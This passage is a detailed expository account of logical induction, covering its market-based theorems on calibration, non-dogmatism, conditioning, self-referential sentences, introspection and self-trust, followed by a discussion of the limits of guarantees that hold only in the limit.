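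This is a special case of a theorem about linear inequalities. Count a true sentence as 1 and a false one as 0, and let Aₙ be a weighted sum of sentences, possibly with a constant added. The weights may depend continuously on market prices, but their sizes must add up to no more than some fixed bound, and a program must be able to write Aₙ down in polynomial time. Then

lim inf (lowest value of Aₙ in any consistent world) ≤ lim inf P∞(Aₙ) ≤ lim inf Pₙ(Aₙ),

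and the reversed inequalities hold for the highest value and the lim sup. For example, if a second program's reporting an error on input n always means that prg(n)=0, the price of "prg(n)=0" on day n will not stay noticeably below the price of the error. If exactly three of seven sentences are true for each n, the seven prices will add up to nearly 3, even while nobody can tell which three are true. News about one sentence may raise or lower its price, and the other prices then have to make up the difference.

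These results meet demand 3 and imply the inductive coherence that the modified Demski prior achieved. They do not make prices coherent on every day, which is impossible for any computable market. Because of the bound on the weights, they also don't cover cases with n possible outcomes on day n, such as which of n runners wins a simulated race.

### Frequencies

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate demand 4 with the digit of π at position Ack(n,n), where Ack is the extremely fast-growing Ackermann function. The first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is 2^2^2^65536 − 3. The nth digit would be a poor example because a trader has time polynomial in n and can calculate it, so a logical inductor's prices on day n will approach the right answer instead of 10%.

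To define what looks random to a market, they use weightings. A weighting gives each n a number wₙ between 0 and 1, and these numbers must add up to infinity. If they are all 0 or 1, the weighting simply selects some of the sentences. A program must be able to write down a formula for wₙ in polynomial time, and the formula may use market prices continuously, as a trader's formulas do. Let tᵢ be 1 if φᵢ is a theorem and 0 if the theory refutes it. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every such weighting,

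(w₁t₁ + ... + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + ... + wₙ) tends to p.

If a quickly computable sequence of sentences φₙ is pseudorandom with frequency p, then the price Pₙ(φₙ) tends to p. Suppose p is 10% but the price is below 5 cents infinitely often. A trader buys at those prices, never holding more than one share in total of sentences that haven't yet been settled. The amounts it buys form a weighting, so about one in ten of its shares pays $1. It spends less than 5 cents per share and receives about 10 cents per share on average. If the price were above 15 cents infinitely often, another trader would profit by selling. The theorem about sequences of theorems is the case p = 1, since every weighting of a list of theorems gives a frequency of exactly 1.

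Garrabrant and colleagues assume that no weighting can pick out the 7s more often than chance. Under that assumption, the price of "the digit of π at position Ack(n,n) is a 7" tends to 10%. This price is temporary, because it goes to 0 or 1 once the deductive process has determined the digit.

The earlier algorithms could each meet one of these two demands, but a logical inductor meets both. For the program that imitates a 30% coin on even inputs and has no stable frequency on odd ones, its price for "prg(n)=1" tends to 30% on the even inputs, and its prices for the two possible outputs add up to nearly 1 on the odd ones.

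### Calibration

A reasoner can assign the right probabilities and still look badly calibrated. Garrabrant and colleagues construct a sequence of sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Every sentence in the kth cluster states that the digit of π at position Ack(k,k) is even, so the sentences in a cluster are either all true or all false. A reasoner who cannot predict these digits should give each sentence a probability of 50%. Suppose the first four clusters are false, true, true and false. The share of true sentences is 0% after the first cluster, 91% after the second, 99% after the third and 10% after the fourth. As with the fair coins on which the standard methods of combining expert advice failed, the latest cluster always outweighs the earlier ones, so the share never settles.

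The calibration theorem applies to any quickly computable sequence of sentences that the theory can decide. For an interval of prices such as 0.79 to 0.81, the nth sentence counts if its price on day n lies in the interval, with gradually smaller weights near the ends. If the total weight is infinite, the weighted share of true sentences has a limit point in the interval, even if it does not converge. This means that the share comes arbitrarily close to some value in the interval infinitely often. If the share does converge, its limit is in the interval.

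A limit point is a weak guarantee. In the clusters, the share of true sentences passes through 50% whenever a true cluster follows a false one or the reverse, which is enough to satisfy the theorem. But on most days, far more or far less than half of the "50%" sentences on record would be true.

Calibration is also easy to fake. A forecaster whose "80%" claims come true only 70% of the time can mix in some certainties at 80% to raise the average. A second theorem is harder to cheat, because it allows any weighting of the kind used to define pseudorandomness. A weighting might select every third sentence, or the days on which some other price is high. For each one, the running average of price minus truth value,

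Σ wᵢ(Pᵢ(φᵢ) − tᵢ) / Σ wᵢ,

has 0 as a limit point, and if it converges, it converges to 0. To see why, note that the steps of this average shrink towards zero, so it cannot keep jumping over 0 without coming close to it. If 0 were not a limit point, the average would eventually stay above some positive margin or below some negative one. The prices would then be too high or too low on average, and a trader could sell or buy accordingly. The full proof also has to limit how much the trader risks on open sentences.

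The average converges to 0 if feedback arrives in time. Two conditions are enough. The first is that the weighting selects only sentences numbered f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on, where f is increasing, f(n) is greater than n, and a program can calculate f(n) in time polynomial in f(n). The second is that a program can settle sentence f(n) in a number of steps at most proportional to f(n+1), so that each answer is available by about the time of the next prediction. In the clusters, one can select a single sentence, then skip clusters until there has been time to calculate that sentence's digit before selecting another. A logical inductor is unbiased in the ordinary sense on sentences selected this way.

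A further theorem fixes the price of all the other sentences in the clusters. It assumes the right frequency only under patient weightings, whose total weight between day n and day f(n) never exceeds some constant. The trader in the proof is patient because it never has more than one share open. If the digits look like fair coin tosses under every patient weighting, the logical inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n tends to 50%, the right probability, even though its calibration record never stops oscillating.

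### Non-dogmatism

If the theory does not prove φ, then P∞(φ) is less than 1, and if the theory does not refute φ, then P∞(φ) is greater than 0. To prove the second half, suppose that the price of φ tends to 0 although the theory does not refute it. A trader with $1 buys one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on, halving the threshold each time. After ten purchases it has spent less than a dollar and holds ten shares. Since the deductive process never refutes φ, some plausible world always makes φ true, and in that world the trader is more than $9 ahead. The number of shares grows without limit as the price keeps falling, so the trader exploits the market without ever collecting a payout. The proof of the first half is similar, with a trader that sells shares as the price approaches $1.

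The non-dogmatism theorem is weaker than Cromwell's law, because it only rules out prices that converge to 0 or 1 for sentences that can be neither proved nor disproved. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that a logical inductor may price a sentence at 0 or 1 on some days before it has been proved or disproved. Unlike a Bayesian, the inductor always recovers from such a price if it is wrong.

The distance from the extremes depends on how simple the sentence is. Let κ(φ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs φ, in a programming language where no complete program is the beginning of another. For each logical inductor there is a positive constant C such that, if the theory does not refute φ,

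P∞(φ) ≥ C · 2^(−κ(φ)),

and if the theory does not prove φ, P∞(φ) is at most 1 − C · 2^(−κ(φ)). The proof uses a series of traders. Trader k buys up to k + 1 shares of any sentence whose price is below 2^(−κ(φ))/(k + 1). It spends at most 2^(−κ(φ)) dollars on each sentence, and these amounts add up to no more than $1. If no constant C worked, every trader in the series would find a sentence cheap enough to buy in full, and trader k would be at least k dollars ahead in some plausible world. One trader can combine traders 4, 16, 64 and so on with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. It risks at most a dollar, and its gains of about 2, 4, 8 and so on have no upper bound.

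### Whole theories

Logical inductors also meet demand 7, which extends non-dogmatism to theories with infinitely many axioms. If a program can list a sequence of sentences that are jointly consistent with the theory the inductor starts from, there is a positive ε such that P∞(φₙ) ≥ ε for every φₙ in the sequence. If ZFC is consistent and the inductor starts from pure logic, applying this result to the conjunctions "the first n axioms of ZFC are true" shows that the inductor gives the whole of ZFC a positive probability.

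The proof can use another series of traders, in which trader k buys a total of k + 1 shares in these conjunctions at prices below 1/(k + 1) dollars, so it spends less than $1. Some world makes all the conjunctions true, and in that world the trader is at least k dollars ahead. If the probabilities of the conjunctions tended to 0, every trader in the series could buy all its shares below its price limit, and one trader could again combine them.

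### Predicting observations

Demand 8 compares the reasoner with the universal semimeasure M, which gives a probability M(σ) to every finite string σ of zeros and ones. To represent observations, add sentences b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, about which the theory has no axioms. The string 01101 then corresponds to "not b₁, and b₂, and b₃, and not b₄, and b₅". Let P∞(σ) be the limiting probability of the sentence for σ. There is a positive constant C such that

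P∞(σ) ≥ C · M(σ) for every finite string σ.

The total error of P∞ on any series of observations, measured by the negative logarithm of the probability given to them, therefore exceeds that of M by at most the constant ln(1/C).

The traders in this proof calculate lower estimates of M(σ) that improve with time, and buy shares in strings that the market prices far below those estimates. Each trader spends at most a dollar. Under M, the average payout of trader k's shares is eventually at least k + 1 dollars. Every series of observations is consistent with the theory, and at least one must pay the average or more, so that payout remains plausible.

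The converse fails, because for every constant C there is a string σ with P∞(σ) > C · M(σ). To see why, suppose that bᵢ must be true if the ith program outputs 1 and false if it outputs 0, with no requirement otherwise. A program can list these requirements by running all the programs and recording their outputs. The requirements are consistent, so by demand 7 P∞ gives a positive probability to all of them at once. If M did too, a majority vote among the strings to which M gives relatively high probability would yield a computable rule that assigns a bit to every program and meets all the requirements. No such rule exists, because one could write a program that applies the rule to itself and outputs the opposite bit.

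A similar argument shows that M gives probability 0 to the set of all completions of PA, so conditioning M on more and more of PA's axioms would be an unreliable way to reason about arithmetic. But the theorem compares only M and P∞, neither of which any program can compute, so it does not show that the prices on any given day predict observations well.

### Conditional probabilities

Garrabrant and colleagues define P(φ | ψ) in the usual way, as P(φ and ψ)/P(ψ), but cap it at 1. The cap is necessary because early prices may be incoherent. If "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents on day 17 while ψ costs 1 cent, the ratio is 12.

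Conditioning a logical inductor on a sentence ψ gives a logical inductor for the theory with ψ added as an axiom. One can also condition on a growing list of axioms, using the first n on day n, as long as the list is quickly computable. Conditioning can therefore turn a logical inductor that started with no axioms into one for PA.

The proof translates trades at conditional prices into trades in the original market. Suppose that ψ costs 50 cents and "φ and ψ" costs 20, so the conditional price of φ is 40 cents. A trader in the original market buys one share of "φ and ψ" and sells 0.4 shares of ψ, for a net cost of zero. If ψ is false, the trader neither gains nor loses. If ψ is true, the trader gains 60 cents when φ is true and loses 40 when it is false, exactly as if it had bought φ for 40 cents. Any trader that exploited the conditional prices could be translated in this way into one that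 exploits the original market. The translation divides by the price of ψ, or of the growing conjunction of axioms, and demand 7 keeps that price from falling to 0.

This meets demand 9. In the limit, the conditional probabilities obey Bayes' theorem exactly whenever the conditions have positive probability, and at every stage the conditional market has all the properties of a logical inductor. The theorem does not require the market's prices to move to these conditional values when the deductive process releases ψ.

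### A true generalisation that never becomes certain

Non-dogmatism conflicts with demand 13, Gaifman inductivity. The Π1 sentence "for every x, prg(x) is 0, 1 or 2" is true but independent, so under non-dogmatism its limiting probability is below 1, whereas Gaifman inductivity requires it to be 1.

The trader that prevents certainty sells one share when the price rises above 50 cents, another above 75 cents, another above 87.5 cents, and so on. The first sale risks less than 50 cents, the second less than 25, the third less than 12.5, and so on, so the total risk is less than a dollar. If the price tended to $1, the trader would sell more and more shares and keep the proceeds in any world where the general sentence is false. Such worlds, in which prg outputs something else for an extra number, always remain plausible.

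Checking more cases doesn't raise the limiting probability of the general hypothesis. Each case "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" is a theorem, so in the limit any finite number of cases together has probability 1. In the raven example, the probability of the general hypothesis after n confirmations was h/cₙ. Here cₙ is 1 for every n, so the probability stays at h, which is below 1 and need not be close to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues note that their theorems do not make the limiting probability of "PA is consistent" particularly high.

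A logical inductor does much better on any particular computation. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) symbols or fewer" tends to $1, because each of these sentences is a theorem if PA is consistent. Similarly, if a program never halts but the theory cannot prove this, the price of "it halts at some time" stays above $0 forever, while the price on day n of "it halts within f(n) steps" tends to $0.

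Giving up non-dogmatism would not remove the problem, since no computable method with a coherent limit can meet demand 13. Non-dogmatism is also useful, because it keeps the probabilities of "PA is consistent" and its negation positive. One can therefore add either as a new axiom by conditioning, and the result is still a logical inductor.

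## Self-knowledge and self-trust without contradiction

Demand 10 is that a reasoner know what it knows, and demand 11 is that it expect its later beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones. Of the twelve demands that logical inductors meet, these two seemed most likely to conflict with the others. A reasoner that can describe its own beliefs can also form sentences about them that seem to have no right answer, and several famous theorems of logic come from such sentences.

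### What a theory cannot prove about itself

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that PA, if it is consistent, does not prove the sentence "PA is consistent". The same holds for every consistent theory that includes PA and has axioms a program can list. Self-trust for PA would mean proving "if PA proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ. When φ is a contradiction, that sentence amounts to "PA is consistent", so PA, if consistent, cannot prove all of these sentences.

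Löb's theorem goes further. PA proves "if PA proves φ, then φ" only for those φ that it proves anyway. Suppose PA proves this sentence for some φ. Then the theory PA + "not φ" proves that PA does not prove φ. But if PA does not prove φ, adding "not φ" to PA cannot produce a contradiction. The new theory therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent, which means PA proves φ.

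Yudkowsky (2013) explains in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* why this worried researchers at MIRI. If an AI accepted only successors whose proofs it could trust, it seemed that each generation would need a weaker proof system than the last.

Similarly, a coherent reasoner can't always know its own probabilities exactly. Suppose it did, and consider the sentence "my probability for this sentence is below 80%". If its probability is below 80%, it is certain that the sentence is true, so the probability should be 100%. If its probability is 80% or more, it is certain that the sentence is false, so the probability should be 0%. No value works, however much computing power the reasoner has.

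### The reflection principle of 2013

Logicians had two standard responses to the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true". One was to discuss truth only in a separate, richer language, and the other was to accept that some sentences are neither true nor false. The second response also leaves many harmless statements about a self-referring system without truth values, according to an excerpt in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013). The excerpt comes from *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, in which Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász used probabilities instead. Christiano brought the idea to a week-long workshop, where the four proved that one version after another could not work. A day after the workshop was supposed to end, they found a version that worked.

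They add a symbol P to the language of a theory and look for coherent probabilities Pr that the symbol describes correctly. One might require, for all rational numbers a and b, that

a < Pr(φ) < b if and only if Pr("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

As *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains, this is impossible. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) < 1". Then Pr(G) is below 1 exactly when Pr("P(G) < 1") = 1, which is exactly when Pr(G) = 1. The four therefore kept only one direction:

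if a < Pr(φ) < b, then Pr("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

Now let G be equivalent to "P(G) < 0.8". If Pr(G) were above 0.8, the reasoner would be certain of this and so certain that G is false, which would make Pr(G) equal to 0. If Pr(G) were below 0.8, the same reasoning would make it equal to 1. So Pr(G) must be exactly 0.8. The principle then makes the reasoner certain that P(G) lies between 0.79 and 0.81, and between 0.7999 and 0.8001, but the reasoner remains uncertain which side of 0.8 it is on. The reasoner gives 80% probability to P(G) being slightly below 0.8 and 20% to it being 0.8 or slightly above. Any difference from 0.8 is infinitesimal, like 1 divided by one of the infinitely large numbers in some models of PA.

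The proof that such probabilities exist uses a fixed-point theorem. For any coherent Pr, list all the true statements of the form "a < P(φ) < b" about it, and let F(Pr) be the set of coherent probabilities that give every statement on the list probability 1. The goal is a Pr that belongs to its own F(Pr). Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to maps that send a point to a set, provides one under these conditions:

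- The coherent probabilities form a non-empty set that is convex (it includes all mixtures of its members) and compact (roughly, closed and bounded).
- Each F(Pr) is convex, and it is never empty, because one can take any world of the theory and let the symbol P stand for Pr there.
- If Pr₁, Pr₂, ... approach Pr, and members Q₁, Q₂, ... of their sets approach Q, then Q belongs to F(Pr).

The last condition depends on the intervals excluding their endpoints. If Pr(φ) lies strictly between a and b, so does Prₖ(φ) for all large k. Each such Qₖ therefore gives "a < P(φ) < b" probability 1, and so does Q. The condition would fail for exact statements. If Prₖ(φ) is 0.8 − 1/k, for example, each Qₖ may be certain of "P(φ) < 0.8", and so may Q, although Pr(φ) is exactly 0.8.

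Yudkowsky called the result nonconstructive, since it shows that the probabilities exist but not how to compute them. No program could compute them exactly, because they are coherent over arithmetic. One commenter on his announcement pointed out that Pr may not be definable in the language, so the symbol P need not correspond to any description of how the reasoner works. Another thought that a one-directional principle might say too little. One of the paper's authors replied that the missing direction still holds if the intervals include their endpoints, and that programmers don't rely on exact comparisons of decimals either.

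According to the *Walkthrough*, a reasoner that obeys the principle cannot be certain of the general statement that it does so, because that certainty leads to a contradiction. Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to express self-referential probability*, argues instead that principles about knowing one's own probabilities should be stated using a truth predicate.

### Prices for sentences about prices

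A logical inductor needs no extra symbol to refer to its own beliefs. Those beliefs are prices computed by a program, so "the price of φ on day n is above 70 cents" is an ordinary sentence about a computation, and it can be proved or disproved in PA by tracing the program's steps.

The introspection theorem covers quickly computable sequences of sentences φₙ and of bounds aₙ and bₙ. Let δₙ be any quickly computable sequence of positive margins that shrinks to 0. Then there are errors εₙ, also shrinking to 0, such that on every day n:

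- if Pₙ(φₙ) lies between aₙ + δₙ and bₙ − δₙ, the price of "aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ" is above 1 − εₙ;
- if Pₙ(φₙ) lies outside the range from aₙ − δₙ to bₙ + δₙ, the price of that sentence is below εₙ.

Suppose φₙ costs 75 cents on infinitely many days while "φₙ costs more than 70 cents today" costs only 60 cents. A trader's formulas can use today's prices, so a trader can buy the second sentence whenever φₙ is clearly above 70 cents, without knowing anything else about φₙ. Each share pays $1 once the deductive process has worked out that day's prices.

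Garrabrant and colleagues worried about where the regress of knowing that one knows should stop. With logical induction, it can continue to any fixed depth, because the sentences about the prices of φₙ also form a quickly computable sequence. The theorem therefore applies to them, then to sentences about *their* prices, and so on. However, each level may take longer to learn, and the theorem guarantees nothing about any one sentence on any one day.

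### The liar sentence at 80 cents

For each day n, Gödel's methods for constructing self-referring sentences give a sentence χₙ that PA proves equivalent to "the price of χₙ on day n is below 80 cents". The price of χₙ on day n tends to 80 cents as n grows.

To prove this, suppose that the price is below 75 cents infinitely often. A trader buys one share when the price is 75 cents or less, and proportionally less as the price rises from there, down to nothing at 80 cents. Whenever it buys, the price is below 80 cents, so the sentence is true and each share pays $1. If the price is above 85 cents infinitely often, another trader sells in the same way. Whenever it sells, the sentence is false, so the trader keeps all the money. The same argument works with any margin in place of 5 cents.

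The profits nearly vanish when the price is close to 80 cents. At 79.99 cents, the first trader buys only 0.002 shares and makes 0.04 cents. A trader that could react sharply to the price would still profit every day, as with the similar sentence at 50 cents. But continuous trades balance at 80 cents, and the fixed-point construction finds prices near that point.

The argument against exact self-knowledge now fails because the introspection theorem guarantees nothing about prices within δₙ of the bound. For large n, the market gives nearly 100% to "the price of χₙ today is between 79 and 81 cents", but only about 80% to "it is below 80 cents", which is equivalent to χₙ. Unlike in the 2013 paper, each day's price is an ordinary fraction, and it is either below 80 cents or not. Anyone can find out which by calculating it afterwards, and the price of χₙ then goes to $1 or $0.

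The 80% also has to match how often the sentences are true. If we check only days far enough apart that a trader can calculate one day's outcome before betting on the next, then by the earlier theorem on prompt feedback, the share of true sentences on those days tends to 80%. If only half were true, a trader could sell each one for 80 cents and make an average profit of 30 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate self-reference by imagining a friend with a precise brain scanner. The friend asks what probability you give the claim "You will give this claim a probability below 80% at 10 o'clock tomorrow." Becoming more confident that the claim is true, or that it is false, makes you more likely to be wrong. The best you can do is settle on a probability so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will read above or below it.

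A sentence that asserts its own high probability causes the opposite difficulty. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* studies such "truth-teller" sentences in the 2013 framework. If H is equivalent to "P(H) > 0.8", then Pr(H) can be either 0 or 1, since assigning 0 makes H false and assigning 1 makes it true. The reflection principle prevents contradiction but does not always determine a sentence's probability.

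### Trusting later prices

To state what a reasoner thinks of its later beliefs, one needs expected values. For a quantity X between 0 and 1, the expected value on day n is the average of the n prices

Pₙ("X > 0"), Pₙ("X > 1/n"), ..., Pₙ("X > (n−1)/n").

If the market assigns probability 1 to X being 0.73, this average is 0.8 on day 10 and 0.73 on day 100. Let f(n) be a later day, such as day 2ⁿ, and let Q be the price of φₙ on that day. The first theorem about the future, "no expected net update", states that the difference between Pₙ(φₙ) and the day-n expected value of Q tends to 0 as n grows.

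Bayesians obey the same law with respect to new evidence. If a detective thinks tomorrow's clue is equally likely to raise the probability of a suspect's guilt to 90% or lower it to 30%, the probability today has to be 60%. Suppose a share of φₙ costs 60 cents in a market, while the expected value of Q, its price on day f(n), is 70 cents. A trader can buy a share of φₙ and sell, for 70 cents, a bundle of shares that will pay about Q dollars. On day f(n) the trader sells the share of φₙ for Q dollars, which covers the payout on the bundle, and keeps about 10 cents.

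A reasoner can satisfy this law without trusting its later self. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine one that gives φ a probability of 50% and is sure that it will later find out whether φ is true, but expects to respond by giving φ a probability of 0 if φ is true and 1 if φ is false. The expected value of Q is still 50%, so the reasoner satisfies the law while believing that its later self will be completely wrong.

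A stronger theorem rules this out. Count φₙ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and let w be a weight between 0 and 1 that depends continuously on the prices of day f(n). Then, with an error that tends to 0,

Eₙ(φₙ · w) ≈ Eₙ(Q · w).

For the insane reasoner, taking w = Q makes the left side 0 and the right side 0.5. For a logical inductor the two sides must agree, and a short calculation then gives demand 11 in nearly its original words. Measure the error of a probability by its squared distance from the truth. With p for today's price, the expected error of p is p − p², and that of Q is p − Eₙ(Q²). Their difference is

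Eₙ(Q²) − p² ≈ Eₙ((Q − p)²),

which is never negative. So the inductor expects its later price to be at least as accurate as its present one, and the expected improvement grows with the expected size of the change. In the detective's case, the expected error falls from 0.24 to 0.15.

The self-trust theorem chooses w to pick out the cases in which the later price is high. For a threshold p, let

- w = 0 if Q is at most p,
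- w = (Q − p)/δₙ if Q is between p and p + δₙ,
- w = 1 if Q is at least p + δₙ,

where the margins δₙ shrink to 0. Since w is positive only when Q is above p, Eₙ(Q · w) is at least p · Eₙ(w). The theorem above then gives

Eₙ(φₙ · w) ≥ p · Eₙ(w),

again with an error that tends to 0. Roughly, if the inductor learned that it would later give φₙ more than 95%, it would give φₙ at least 95% now. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the inductor is not proving that whatever it later believes is true.

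The guarantee is empty when Eₙ(w) tends to 0. If the inductor is nearly sure that it will never give φₙ a probability of 95%, the theorem does not determine what it would believe after learning otherwise.

### Why the threshold cannot be sharp

A simpler theorem would use the exact condition "Q is at least p", but it would be false. Let λₙ be equivalent to "the price of λₙ on day f(n) is below 80 cents". The later price Q tends to 80 cents, as before, and by "no expected net update" so does today's price. The price of "Q is at least 80 cents" therefore tends to 20 cents. Sharp self-trust would require the price of "λₙ is true and Q is at least 80 cents" to be at least about

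0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

But this combination is contradictory for every n, so its price tends to 0.

With the gradual threshold at 80 cents, Q is so close to 0.8 that w is almost 0 even when Q is above it. Both sides of the inequality tend to 0, so there is no conflict. With the threshold at 79 cents, w is nearly 1, and the inequality only requires 0.80 to be at least 0.79.

Garrabrant and colleagues think sharp self-trust would be undesirable even if it were possible. A reasoner that learns its later price for λₙ will be exactly 80 cents can work out that λₙ is false, so it should disagree with its later self. If it learns only that the price will be extremely close to 80 cents, it should give λₙ a probability of about 80%. They describe this kind of self-trust as a subtle subject that deserves its own paper.

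### Trusting the axioms

Suppose PA is consistent, and let f be any computable function. For large n, a logical inductor over PA is nearly certain by day n that PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols. For example, f(n) could be the length of the longest proof that the nth method of searching for a contradiction would examine. The inductor comes to expect each method to fail long before anyone could finish running it.

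Gödel's second theorem permits this because PA proves each of these sentences separately, by checking every string of symbols up to the given length. PA cannot prove the single sentence that covers every length at once, and by non-dogmatism the inductor never becomes certain of it either. *Reflective Bayesianism* uses Gödel's and Tarski's theorems to illustrate a general gap between what a view asserts and what someone would have to believe to agree with it. For example, someone who relies on PA presumably thinks it is consistent, although PA does not prove that it is.

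The inductor can similarly learn to expect its own prices to be reasonable. The sentence "The inductor's price for 0=1 on day f(n) is below one cent" is true for all large enough n, and PA can prove each true case by tracing the program's computation, so the price of this sentence on day n also tends to $1.

An inductor over PA also learns to trust stronger theories in this limited way, including ZFC, which proves that PA is consistent. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that such trust is easy to achieve on its own, because a program could simply assume that every theory is consistent until it found a contradiction, however long that took. A logical inductor does better when a program can quickly write down a sequence of inconsistent theories. The price on day n of "the nth theory is inconsistent" then tends to $1, however long the shortest contradictions are.

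Prices for claims about whether programs halt follow much the same pattern. For any quickly computable sequence of programs that all halt, the price on day n of "the nth program halts" tends to $1, however long the programs run. If PA proves of each program that it never halts, the price tends to $0. If the programs never halt but PA cannot prove it, the price of "this program halts" for each one tends to a limit strictly between $0 and $1. Even then, for any computable function f, the price on day n of "the nth program halts within f(n) steps" tends to $0.

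None of this solves Alan Turing's halting problem, which asks for a single method to decide whether any given program halts. Suppose we listed all programs, and the price on day n of "the nth program halts" were above 50 cents exactly when that program halts, with only finitely many exceptions. We could then decide whether any program halts by calculating a price and correcting the exceptions, which Turing proved impossible.

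## Since 2016: how much a proof about the limit shows

Almost all the guarantees described so far hold either in the limit or "for all large enough n". Such guarantees are enough to prove that the twelve demands can be met together. It is less clear what they show about good reasoning by someone who has to stop thinking at some point, and most of the later debate is about this.

### One condition and its many consequences

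Garrabrant and colleagues believe that their criterion "captures a portion of what it means to do good reasoning" about logical facts, because it resembles the Dutch book arguments for probability theory and expected utility, and because many different good properties follow from it. Outside their research circle, Aaronson called the paper "major" in *Stuff That's Happened* and noted that it addresses a question readers of his blog kept raising.

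The second reason has some force because ten of the twelve demands were not design goals. A theory in physics similarly gains support when it explains facts that nobody had in mind when framing it. But the criterion is less of a single condition than it looks, because it rules out exploitation by every polynomial-time trader. *Logical Induction* shows that such traders can enforce ten demands that people had already proposed for quite different reasons.

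In slides for a talk by Andrew Critch, one of the five, Garrabrant and colleagues list what turned out to be easier than one might think. Self-trust need not lead to paradox. Learning can outpace deduction by a margin that no computable function bounds, at least on questions that a program can write down quickly. An algorithm can also protect itself against a fairly arbitrary collection of betting strategies, thanks to Brouwer's theorem. They also say that a gambler needs calibration and built-in rules of coherence less than expected to avoid exploitation. Calibration seemed to be necessary only for bets that are settled quickly enough, and the market has to learn to imitate rules of coherence anyway. Critch had not expected a solution of this sort for at least ten years.

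The point about arbitrary collections of strategies also weakens the case for this particular criterion. If the construction works against almost any list of traders, it works against linear-time traders and exponential-time traders, and nothing in the proof is specific to polynomial time. The slides also show a related gap. Expected utility theory has the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, a short list of conditions on preferences that yields the whole theory, and probability theory has its own axioms. The slides have three question marks in the corresponding place for logical uncertainty. The criterion is sufficient for the demands, but nobody had found a minimal set of conditions that would also be sufficient.

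### A bad day 23

Any logical inductor would still be a logical inductor if its prices were badly wrong for one day. For example, on day 23 "1+1=2" could cost nothing and "1+1=3" could cost a dollar, with the proper prices restored on day 24.

To see why, suppose that some trader exploited the altered market. We can copy this trader, leave out its trades from the first 23 days, and write the altered prices into its program as constants wherever its later formulas refer to day 23. From day 24 on, the copy makes the same trades in the original market. The omitted trades involved finitely many shares, so they change the trader's worth by a limited amount. The copy would therefore exploit the original market, which is impossible.

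The same argument covers the first 10^100 days. So no finite record of a reasoner's probabilities, however foolish they are, can show whether it is a logical inductor. Someone who wants a standard for judging actual reasoners will find this hard to accept.

One reply is that many respected theorems in statistics and computer science are also about the limit, and this one was meant as an existence proof. That is fair as far as it goes. A better reply is that the 2016 algorithm satisfies more than the criterion. TradingFirm gives the version of trader k with a budget of b dollars a weight of 2^(−k−b). The firm as a whole gains less than $1, and all its other traders together can lose at most $2, so this version's weighted gains stay below $3. Its actual gains in any plausible world are therefore less than

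3 · 2^(k+b) dollars.

Suppose the tenth trader on the list follows a sequence of theorems. When the nth theorem costs less than 90 cents on day n, the trader buys one share, then waits for the proof before buying another. It never risks more than a dollar, so its gains stay below 3 · 2^11 = $6,144. It makes at least 10 cents on each share, so it buys fewer than 61,440 shares. After the last of these pays out, the nth theorem always costs at least 90 cents on day n.

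This is a limit on the number of mistakes, a kind of limit often used in machine learning theory. It doesn't restrict when the mistakes happen. Each correction may take as long as a proof does, and the price can be wrong many more times while the trader waits.

The number can also be extremely large. There are about 2^1000 programs of 1,000 bits, so a trader that needs one may be about 2^1000 places down the list, which would make the bound larger than 2^(2^1000). Weighting the traders by program length instead of list position would reduce it to around 2^1000. The proof allows this because it requires only that the weights be positive and keep the firm's total possible losses finite. Traders with short programs would then have the most influence, as short programs do in Solomonoff's predictor.

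No single bound on gains holds for all traders. Imagine a program that, on input n, calculates the market's day-n prices for the thousand sentences "this program outputs 1 on input n", "this program outputs 2 on input n" and so on, then outputs the number whose sentence has the lowest price. For large n the thousand prices add up to nearly $1, so the true sentence costs about a tenth of a cent or less. A trader with the answer written into its program can buy that sentence and multiply its money about a thousandfold in one trade. With a million sentences, the gain would be about a millionfold.

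### Why there can be no timetable

The criterion gives no way to calculate how long to wait, and no further work could supply one that works for every sentence.

No program can name, for every sentence, a day from which the sentence's price stays within 30 cents of its limit. If one could, we could run the logical inductor until that day and answer "yes" if the price was at least 70 cents and "no" otherwise. Theorems have a limit of $1 and refutable sentences a limit of $0, so we would answer "yes" to every theorem and "no" to every sentence PA refutes. The argument that no program decides a completion of PA also shows that no program can do this.

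Timely learning also has no computable deadline: no program can take every quickly computable sequence of sentences and name a day by which the market will have learned it, supposing that the sentences are all theorems or all refutable. Such a program would have to work for a sequence that repeats one sentence forever, since that sequence is quickly computable, and the same argument would then apply to the repeated sentence.

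Garrabrant and colleagues concede that their convergence bounds are poor. Part of this problem cannot be fixed, because it affects every computable method whose beliefs tend to 1 on theorems and 0 on refutable sentences, whether or not the method uses a market. Demands 1 and 2 already require beliefs to converge in this way.

This makes the comparison with other theorems about the limit less reassuring. When the only known algorithm for a problem is slow, someone may still find a fast one, unless the problem provably has none. Logical induction is similar to the case where no fast algorithm exists, since it provably has no computable waiting time, let alone a short one.

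On the other side, a learner's speed always depends on what there is to learn. Two hypotheses about a series of coin tosses that first disagree on toss 1,000,000 can't be told apart before then, and nobody takes this as a fault in Bayes' theorem. The mistake bound shows that logical induction is somewhat similar, since it makes fewer mistakes on patterns that a simple trader can spot, but it can't have a schedule that holds for every sentence.

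### Are beliefs known only in the limit of any use?

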